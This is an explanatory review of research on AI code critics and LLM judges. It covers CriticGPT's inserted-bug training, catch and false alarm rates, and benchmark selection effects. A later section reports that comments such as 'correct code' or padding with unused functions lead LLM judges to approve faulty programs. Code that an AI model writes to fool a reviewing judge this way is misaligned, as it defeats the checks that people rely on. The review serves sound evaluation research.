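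The study can't show whether critics can tell buggy code from a correct version of the same code, because nobody confirmed that ChatGPT's original answers were correct before the bugs were inserted. McAleese and colleagues instead measured how often critiques contained invented or trivial problems, which isn't the same as a false alarm rate on correct code.

### What people and critics found

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. Even so, ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and CriticGPT caught even more.

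McAleese and colleagues show the overall catch rates in charts, without stating the numbers. They say people caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter, with contractors working alone making fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

The text gives only one catch rate, and it comes from an unusual subset. The team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critics therefore named many bugs that the classifier failed to recognise, whereas Saunders's models had recognised more flaws than they could name. But the classifier and the critics were trained differently, so this doesn't show that critics report everything they could detect.

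Contractors also compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The figures count a tie as half a win.

| Kind of bug | Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Model critiques against human critiques | More than 80% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against people | 62.8% |
| Natural | People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

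These are preferences, so they also reflect qualities such as accuracy and brevity. The models' lead is smaller on natural bugs partly because the team collected only bugs that a contractor had already spotted during ordinary rating work.

#### What the training added

By extrapolating from a family of smaller models, the team estimated that ChatGPT, without CriticGPT's training, would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. They call this estimate naive, and it applies only to bugs of the kind CriticGPT had trained on.

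The gain depended on training with inserted bugs. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code performed far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rated this comparison instead of humans. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the training ratings were the cause. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, which would have given the reward model noisier examples to learn from.

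Training on inserted bugs also narrowed the range of errors the critic reported. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without its search step did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to mention many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. A critic can therefore score well on new inserted bugs and still miss errors that nobody thought to insert.

### Catching more and inventing more

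CriticGPT's comments on the path check show the trade-off between catching more bugs and reporting more that don't exist. Alongside its correct comment, it flagged opening the file in read mode as a problem because the code might need to write to the file, though the task hadn't mentioned writing.

The team's search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, adjusts this balance without retraining the critic. It makes the critic start a quotation from the answer, which forces it to comment on some passage. The search samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each in four ways with another quotation and comment. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. It picks the one with the highest value of

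reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two quoted passages and 0.4 to a critique with five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two to five quoted passages per critique, and used the one that averaged four for their main results.

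Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT on natural bugs but could also be less thorough. The search let it report more problems while keeping false claims down. The search also made ChatGPT more thorough, but ChatGPT still made more false claims than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best assistant, because finding out would require collecting data and training a separate assistant for each setting.

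#### Reviewers with a critic's help

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer false or trivial claims. At every search setting, CriticGPT made more of these claims than equally comprehensive reviews from these contractors. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

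Another experiment found less benefit. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and studied 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it listed. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. Even developers who received a review naming every planted problem saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

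This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain without making it behave wrongly, and the GPT-4 reviews came from a single general prompt. Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who had an AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, so if the AI misses a subtle bug, they may be less likely to look where it is.

### Problems in answers that people had rated flawless

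McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

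The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of all the flawless answers that a second person rated, so the critic didn't necessarily find four times as many bad answers. Out of 1,000 flawless answers, second raters working alone would mark down 60. If the critic flagged 200 of the same answers, its reviewers would confirm serious problems in 48, and if it flagged 500, they would confirm them in 120. The two methods would find equally many if the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how many it flagged.

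The critic makes better use of people's time. With it, reviewers confirmed a serious problem in about one of every four answers they checked, compared with one in 17 without it. Part of the difference could be persuasion, because reviewers with the critic read its criticism before they judged the answer.

### How the filter changes a catch rate

The rule that a critic must miss each bug at least once in three tries favours bugs that are hard for that critic. If the critic misses a bug with probability m on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that the bug passes the filter is

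1 − (1 − m)³

A bug that the critic misses 20% of the time has a 49% chance of entering the test set, about eight times the 6% chance for a bug it misses 2% of the time.

Suppose contractors write 1,000 bugs of three levels of difficulty and discard every bug that fails the filter.

| Chance that the critic misses the bug | Chance of passing the filter | Bugs written | Bugs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
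| 2% | 0.06 | 700 | 41 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 200 | 98 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 238 |

The critic would catch 87% of all 1,000 bugs but only 58% of the 238 that pass the filter. The filter's real effect on OpenAI's test set is unknown, because contractors didn't always follow the rule and nobody recorded how hard the discarded bugs were. The catch rates measured on that set therefore don't carry over to ordinary bugs, even in equally short programs.

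If anything, the filter makes the critics' performance relative to people more impressive, because the contractors picked bugs that a critic, rather than a person, had missed. But it makes comparisons between critics less reliable. Choosing bugs that ChatGPT missed lowers ChatGPT's score more than the score of a critic that tends to miss different bugs.

#### Filters in other test sets

Many test sets have a filter of this kind, even when nobody designed one. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI auditor on short Python programs written by a small Claude model. He kept faulty programs only if they passed the visible tests and failed a stricter hidden set, so the visible tests removed 60 of the 170 faulty programs. A single reading by the auditor flagged 10.7% of the remaining 110. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the correct programs.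 Dong points out that these figures apply only to the harder bugs that remain, not to all the bugs the model writes.

Human review has a similar effect. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. They counted a bug as caught if an AI reviewer named it in its top five comments. The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those found later. The two groups may differ in other ways, but bugs that got past people are plausibly harder for AI too.

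Filtering the bugs in a test can also make it too easy. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's newer reviewer different amounts of computing power and measured how many known issues it found. An earlier AI reviewer had reported these issues, and people had confirmed them. The test therefore left out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, so the results don't show whether the newer one can find them. The newer reviewer found known issues more often in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the same underlying model as the reviewer.

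### What the 2024 experiment left open

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't look through a larger project. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread across many lines, which can be hard to locate or explain. They also acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from a model's natural errors, and that CriticGPT still made many complaints that were trivial or about problems that didn't exist.

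The researchers wanted to catch more bugs to give ChatGPT better training data, but they didn't test whether an assistant trained on ratings made with the critic writes better code than one trained on ratings made without it. They assumed that better bug detection would help, while noting that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the ratings.

One experiment did measure the final judgement directly, and the results were mostly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The team had drawn many samples from ChatGPT to find solutions to these problems, but each solution got only one critique. They suspect this imbalance in computing power explains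 the failure.

### Critics since CriticGPT

Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI's newer reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs. Other researchers have trained critics without planting bugs or tested reviewers on real bugs in large projects.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic using program tests instead of human ratings. The critic comments on a solution to a programming problem, another model revises the solution, and the critic earns a reward if the revision passes the tests. On a set of competition problems, one round of critique and revision raised the share solved from 7.9% to 11.8%, and three rounds raised it to 15.2%. The same base model without critic training reached 8.4% after one round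 of criticising its own work.

Rewarding a critic when the revised code passes tests removes the need to plant bugs and rate critiques, but the critic learns only about errors that the tests can detect. If the original code already passes, a comment that correctly identifies an unsafe default earns no extra reward. The critic also doesn't always need to name the exact bug, because the reward measures how useful the critique is for fixing the program. A vague suggestion to start again can earn as much reward as a precise comment if the new solution works.

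*CIVER* (2026) addresses invented faults by checking each critique against edited versions of the code. It generates candidate repairs for the claimed defect and trains a verifier to respond strongly to relevant repairs but not to unrelated edits. The system distinguishes defective code from its repaired version with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The CriticGPT study did not include a paired test of this kind.

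#### Deleting code on purpose

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) created errors by removing one necessary piece from each of a set of official, correct fixes for software issues. The hardest cases were 15 fixes that had lost a branch of their logic but still ran. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these, and a small Llama model caught 7%. When the prompt named the missing piece, both models caught all 15.

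So the models could recognise the omission once somebody pointed it out, but they often failed to find it themselves. Giving them guesses about what might be missing didn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues tried this on 32 real fixes written by a coding agent, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective ones but also 86% of the acceptable ones.

One natural omission from the same study came from an agent that had to make a database query reject values other than true and false. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still let 1 through, even though the agent had written a test for the new behaviour.

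#### Natural bugs in whole projects

AI reviewers have improved quickly on natural bugs. Between February and July 2026, the overall catch rate in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. The reviewers worked on real code changes with access to the surrounding project, which CriticGPT never had. However, the score counts only known bugs and doesn't penalise false claims among a reviewer's five comments.

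The same agents did worse on private industrial code, by up to 25.5%. Finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the project beyond the diff. The researchers checked a sample of 40 tasks from their collection and judged that 37 contained a real bug a reviewer could have detected, so a few of the misses may be faults in the benchmark.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses another set of real defects, reports a much lower catch rate. The strongest review agent it tested found only about a third of the known defects. The gap shows how much a catch rate depends on the test set, even when every bug in it is natural. It doesn't show that reviewers got worse, because the two benchmarks use different bugs and different agents.

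### Bugs that models insert

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping to get errors closer to those an assistant makes by itself. Models can produce many bugs, but recent work shows that realistic ones are harder to get.

Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, started with 3,043 faulty programs that people had written for programming contests and 1,361 corrected ones. They asked GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, to each add one bug to every program, which produced 8,808 altered programs in C++, Java and Python. Only 2,722 of these started from a corrected version. The other 6,086 contain a person's bug as well as the model's.

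The researchers checked that the altered programs had valid syntax, but not that each new bug made a program fail. Some of the bugs may therefore be harmless, and a grader that correctly ignored one would seem to have missed an error. In a pilot with 135 programs, a model repaired programs with one kind of bug more often than programs with both kinds, and it repaired none of the C++ programs with both. All the programs were faulty, so the pilot can't measure the false alarm rate.

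A model told only to insert bugs tends to make superficial ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where one model alternates between inserting bugs into software projects and fixing them, plain prompting led to one-line changes. The method also uses the model's failed repairs as new bugs. These are probably closer to natural errors, because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

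*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that rewarding the model only for bugs that break tests can lead it towards unrealistic bugs, and added a set of reference bugs to counter this. Its basic rule accepts a bug only if the altered program runs and fails at least one unit test. That guarantees a real fault, which *Tricky²* can't, but it also excludes many security flaws and unsafe defaults, which can pass every test.

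*Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) instead trains a model to imitate human mistakes, using 10,310 pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people. The model writes only the diff that introduces the bug. The resulting bug-fixing benchmark contains 12,629 faulty programs with their correct counterparts, and these pairs could also be used to measure a critic's paired discrimination. But they would test critics on the kinds of mistake that people make, while much of the code that critics now review comes from other models.

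## How often do LLM judges accept code that does not work?

In published tests, LLM judges that read code without running it accept between 0% and about 80% of faulty programs. The rate depends on the kind of bug, the prompt and the strength of the judge. GPT-4o catches nearly every bug planted in short exercises, but it misses more than a third of the wrong programs that people submitted to coding contests. Judges with high catch rates tend to reject a lot of correct code.

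Several of the studies treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call accepting a buggy program a false positive and rejecting a correct one a false negative. Their false positive rate is the share of bugs the judge misses (100% minus the catch rate), and their false negative rate is the false alarm rate.

### Functions that fail their tests

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models solve programming tasks from the CoderEval benchmark and then judge the results. With human-written reference solutions included, the models had 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions to judge. They saw the task description and the function but no reference answer, and the benchmark's tests determined which functions were correct. Beforehand, the team dropped tasks whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

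GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. In Java, it caught 50% of the faulty functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it caught 65% but rejected 54% of the correct ones, so it flagged faulty functions only 11 percentage points more often than correct ones. The smallest judge, with 1.3 billion parameters, caught 21% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 18% of the correct ones, which is barely better than flagging at random.

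The researchers also read a sample of 15 wrongly accepted functions per judge. In 37% of cases the judge had overlooked incorrect behaviour, such as the lack of a null check that the description explicitly asked for. In 32% the judge's input didn't show that the function needed particular code from elsewhere in the project, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. Many of the errors were therefore partly due to missing information, but the judges did no better on functions that didn't depend on outside code.

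### Feedback on student programs

Judges can be even more lenient when they assess comments about code. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) started with 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Models wrote feedback on the programs, and experts labelled almost 6,000 comments from six of the models. About 7.6% were invalid, because they made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there. Fourteen models then judged the comments.

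Most of these judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, so they make feedback look better than it is. The experts considered 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid, but a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones would rate 93% of them as valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching 53.5% of invalid comments and wrongly rejecting 16.2% of valid ones. Jain and colleagues cite it as a model that writes good feedback but struggles to judge it. However, it was better at telling good comments from bad, as measured by the difference between those two rates. Its difference was 37 points, compared with about 21 for a judge that catches 25% and wrongly rejects 4%. It also rejected many more comments, and since so few were invalid, only about 21% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 34% for the more lenient judge.

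### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found almost the opposite pattern. They gave five judges more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The tasks came from HumanEval, whose buggy versions people wrote by hand, and two similar collections, MBPP and QuixBugs. One prompt required only a yes or no, while the most elaborate also required the judge to explain any "no" and fix the code.

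These are the results on HumanEval, with rates in per cent. The last three columns are for the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix.

| Judge | Catch rate, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Paired discrimination | Catch rate, with fix | False alarms, with fix | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 26.2 | 0.71 | 100 | 73.2 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6 | 26.2 | 0.71 | 99.4 | 36.0 | 0.63 |
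| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5 | 25.6 | 0.66 | 94.5 | 34.1 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3 | 35.9 | 0.57 | 95.1 | 48.8 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 57.3 | 0.26 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 0.10 |

With the elaborate prompt, every judge caught a larger share of the bugs but got worse overall at telling buggy code from correct code. GPT-4o missed four fewer bugs but rejected 77 more correct functions. On MBPP, it caught nearly all of the 19 bugs it had missed before, but its rejections of correct code rose from 184 to 451.

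The elaborate prompt requires the verdict before the explanation, so a model that answers directly can't use the explanation to improve its verdict. Jin and Chen think asking for a fix leads the judge to treat the code as faulty. In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the judge claimed there was a general logic error, often without an example to demonstrate it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because the task descriptions can be ambiguous.

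*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested judges only on correct code. GPT-4o's false alarm rate, the share of correct HumanEval functions it rejected, was 47.6% with the yes-or-no prompt and 89% with the elaborate one. The rate fell to 14.6% with a prompt to describe what the program should do, then what the code actually does, and then compare the two. Because the study included no buggy code, it can't show whether this prompt made the judge more accurate or just more lenient. The two studies' false alarm rates for GPT-4o with a yes-or-no prompt on HumanEval differ by 21 percentage points, so small differences between such studies mean little.

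#### Right verdict, wrong reason

Judges often rejected buggy code without identifying the bug. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o named the right type of bug in 59% of the HumanEval functions it correctly rejected, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 65%. Both described the symptom correctly over 97% of the time, but often only by saying that the output would be wrong. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o itself matched the explanations to the bugs.

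Some explanations also contradicted the verdict. Of 147 contradictory answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88% accepted the code while pointing out faults in it. A system that records only the verdict would lose those warnings.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

How often a judge catches bugs depends heavily on where the bugs came from. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both accepted, and used a mutation tool to make one small change to each. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the changed functions, but GPT-4-turbo rejected only 50% to 65% of the incorrect functions that models had written.

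But the judges also sometimes rejected code after harmless changes. The team rewrote the same functions without altering their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted all the originals.

GPT-4o shows a similar difference between planted and natural bugs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on programs submitted to beginners' coding contests, with 200 correct and 200 wrong programs in each of five languages.

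| Judge | Faulty code | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java functions that failed their tests | 50% | 28% | 22 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python functions that failed their tests | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python functions with one machine-made change | 97% | 36% | 61 |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval functions with planted bugs | 98% | 26% | 71 |
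| GPT-4o | Wrong Python submissions to contests | 63% | 15% | 48 |

The HumanEval exercises are short and well known, so a planted bug probably stands out against the standard solution. A wrong contest entry may follow an unusual approach that fails only on certain inputs. The prompts also differed, since Moon and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict.

Who wrote the correct code also affects how often judges reject it. In Crupi and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Jin and Chen's tests used the benchmarks' own reference solutions as the correct code, so a bias against human-written code may account for some of the high false alarm rates they found.

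The task probably explains why the Singapore study found such lenient judges. The strength of the judge can't, because both that study and Jin and Chen's used GPT-4o as a judge. Every student program in the Singapore study was faulty, so any comment claiming to have found a mistake was plausible, and the judge had to work out whether it described the right one. Within a single task, however, stronger judges do much better, as Llama's results in the first table show.

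QuixBugs is a useful check because it consists of classic algorithms with small bugs. With the yes-or-no prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 95% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash about 78% and Mistral Small 60%. The set has only 40 pairs, but the results suggest that weaker judges miss many small bugs even in textbook code.

### Choosing between two programs from a strong model

Bugs in code written by strong models are harder to judge than the bugs in most earlier tests. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,352 pairs of answers, mostly from Claude and Gemini models, to tasks based on contest problems. The judge has to pick the correct program, repair or unit test from each pair. It sees each pair in both orders, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

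Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 26 judges, averaging 82.1% accuracy, although it had been almost perfect on an earlier benchmark. Judges that reason at length before answering did far better than those that don't. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet, which does, averaged 79.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't, averaged 59.1%. The reward model AceCodeRM-32B, which did very well on hand-planted bugs in short functions, scored only 57.8% on pairs of programs here.

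Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% on easy pairs of programs, 90.0% on medium pairs and 62.2% on hard pairs. The researchers defined difficulty by how many of the leading judges got a pair right, so part of that drop results from the definition.

The judges also had more trouble with code from stronger models. Twelve of them averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap may come from harder problems rather than better-hidden bugs. A problem entered the benchmark only if the model had produced both a right and a wrong solution, and a stronger model gets mixed results mainly on harder problems.

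Asking a judge to choose between two programs doesn't separately measure how often it catches wrong code and how often it rejects correct code, and choosing is easier than judging one program at a time. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten open models to score each program from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B scored the correct program higher in 39% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 11%, and both the same in 49%.

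### A boundary bug, line by line

The function below is a made-up example of an off-by-one bug that a judge could easily accept. It should return the highest total sales over any `k` days in a row.

```python
def best_window(sales, k):
    total = sum(sales[:k])
    best = total
    for i in range(k, len(sales) - 1):
        total += sales[i] - sales[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
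```

The first two lines of the body correctly add up the first `k` days and record the result as the best so far. The loop then moves the window forward one day at a time. Its first line correctly adds the day that enters the window and subtracts the day that leaves, and its second correctly updates the best total.

The bug is in the `for` line. The last position in a Python list is its length minus one, so `len(sales) - 1` looks like the right place to stop. But `range` already stops just before its end value, so the loop never reaches the last day. With sales of 4, 1, 3, 2 and 6 and a window of two days, the calculation goes like this:

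| Step | Total | Best |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| `i = 2` | 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 | 5 |
| `i = 3` | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| `i = 4`, which the loop never reaches | 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 | 8 |

The function returns 5 instead of 8. Removing the `- 1` fixes it.

A judge that tries sales of 5, 1, 3 and 2 instead gets the correct answer, 6, because the best window comes first. The function fails only if the last window has a larger total than every other window. With one-day windows and ten different numbers in random order, that happens one time in ten. The function also gives the right answer for an obvious special case, a window as long as the whole list. To expose the bug, the judge has to check the end of the loop with an input whose best window comes last, such as `[1, 2]` with `k = 1`.

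### Proving that a nearly correct program is wrong

The *VIBEPASS* benchmark requires judges to find such inputs. For it, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for contest problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests, with a median of 71%. They chose problems that at least two of three earlier models had failed to solve, preferred programs that pass more tests, and discarded those that crash. Like OpenAI's filter for CriticGPT, this selection favours bugs that are hard to find.

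Twelve models first had to classify each program as faulty or not. If a model classified a program as faulty, it had to write a test that exposed the fault. A test counted if its input was valid, the faulty program gave the wrong output, and a solution accepted by the contest site gave the expected output. In a second condition, the researchers told the models that every program had a bug.

| Judge | Says the program is faulty | Says so and proves it | Proves it when told there is a bug |
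|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 85.0% | 63.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 48.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.6% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.9% | 15.6% | 26.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.4% | 49.9% | 61.3% |

All 173 programs are faulty, so the first column gives a catch rate without a false alarm rate to compare it with. The second column is much harder to inflate because the judge has to supply evidence. By that measure, the best judge caught three quarters of the bugs and the average judge caught half.

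The models' main difficulty was finding an input that exposed the bug. When they were told there was a bug, 86% of their tests had a valid input, but only 64% had one that made the faulty program fail. They nearly always predicted the correct output for such inputs, so 61% of the tests met every condition. Even with this hint, they proved only 34% of the bugs they had missed on their own, compared with 71% of those they had already detected.

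A model's skill at writing code did not reliably predict its skill at finding bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the contest problems but proved 48% of the bugs without a hint, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% and proved 70%.

All of these models date from early 2026 or before. Current ones are probably better, because catch rates on Yang and colleagues' benchmark of real bugs rose sharply between February and July 2026.

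### Off-by-one errors

In *VIBEPASS*, 32% of the bugs are missing edge cases, 28% are incorrect conditions and 27% are off-by-one errors. Bansal and colleagues report results only for all bug types together, so the catch rate for off-by-one errors could be well above or below the average.

Jin and Chen's 2026 study comes closer to a breakdown, but it classifies bugs by the part of the code that is wrong. An off-by-one error could count as a wrong operator, such as `<` instead of `<=`, or as a wrong value, such as an extra `- 1`. When judges correctly rejected code with a wrong operator, they named that type of bug in only 47% of their explanations, compared with 81% for missing logic. So a judge may notice that a loop gives the wrong result but point the programmer to the wrong line.

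Judges also report boundary errors that don't exist. In the same study, they cited an off-by-one or similar boundary error in 553 (13.2%) of their rejections of correct code. GPT-4o made 169 of these claims. A judge that objects to every loop boundary would reject the sales function both with and without the extra `- 1`.

### Names, comments and formatting

Details that don't affect how a program runs can still change an LLM judge's verdict. Moon and colleagues tested this by removing all comments from the contest programs, then adding misleading comments, renaming variables or inserting functions that the program never uses.

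| Change to the program | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 15.3% | 47.8 |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 51.0% | 7.8% | 43.2 |
| Comment implying an expert wrote it | 60.8% | 15.4% | 45.4 |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 71.0% | 20.4% | 50.6 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 82.5% | 39.5% | 43.0 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 55.4% | 12.7% | 42.7 |
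| One unused function added | 67.2% | 22.3% | 44.9 |

The catch rate ranges from 51% to 83%, but the gap between it and the false alarm rate varies much less. The comments mainly affect how readily GPT-4o approves code, whether or not it works. The two words "correct code" had an even stronger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, lowering its catch rate on Python from 83.5% to 58.1% and its false alarm rate from 51.0% to 16.7%.

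Extra code can have a similar effect. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's catch rate on Python from 63.5% to 46.7% and its false alarm rate from 20.3% to 10.7%. The added functions were working solutions to other problems, so they made the programs longer and seemingly more elaborate without changing what they did.

Asking the judge to write test cases first reduced these effects but didn't remove them. With this prompt, the "correct code" comment lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's catch rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and renaming the variables lowered it by 7.4 points instead of 11.7. On the unaltered programs, writing tests raised the catch rate from 63.5% to 69.7% but raised false alarms from 20.3% to 36.2%.

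Removing comments before judging would block some of this manipulation and lower judges' scores only slightly. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, twelve judges averaged 70.3% on code with its original comments and 69.3% without them. They averaged 71.4% when they saw the model's whole answer, including the text around the code.

Irrelevant cues in a judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added such cues and left the answers unchanged. A distracting cue lowered a GPT judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Cues that favoured one of the two answers raised accuracy when that answer was correct and lowered it when it was wrong. A test that always puts the correct answer in the favoured position would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy.

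## Do AI reviewers find security flaws in a code change?

The best AI reviewers of 2026 find about three quarters of the known security flaws in real code changes when they can read the whole project. Most models can barely tell a vulnerable function from its patched version when they see only that function. Reviewers also sometimes reject a dangerous change because of a different problem, so the programmer never hears about the security flaw.

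### Vulnerable functions and their patched twins

When programmers fix a security flaw, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the fix, so researchers can get a faulty version and a correct version of the same function. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, collected 5,480 such pairs in C and C++ for a benchmark called PrimeVul. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. Many security fixes are small, such as changing a buffer size, correcting a data type or adding a check.

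A model sees each function separately and says whether it is vulnerable. It gets a pair right only if it flags the old version and clears the patched one. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 12.9% of 564 pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing. That comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-4 flagged both versions in 54.3% of pairs, and a model that flags most functions has few chances to get a pair right. GPT-4 flagged only the patched version in 8.3% of pairs. Its paired discrimination (the share of pairs it got right minus the share it got backwards) was 0.05, compared with −0.02 for guessing, so it could tell some pairs apart, but very few.

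Newer models do somewhat better. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got 7% to 18% right. The same models judged 1,000 pairs from a larger pool that includes PrimeVul. The first four columns of figures are percentages of those pairs.

| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the patched version | Paired discrimination |
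|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 0.03 |

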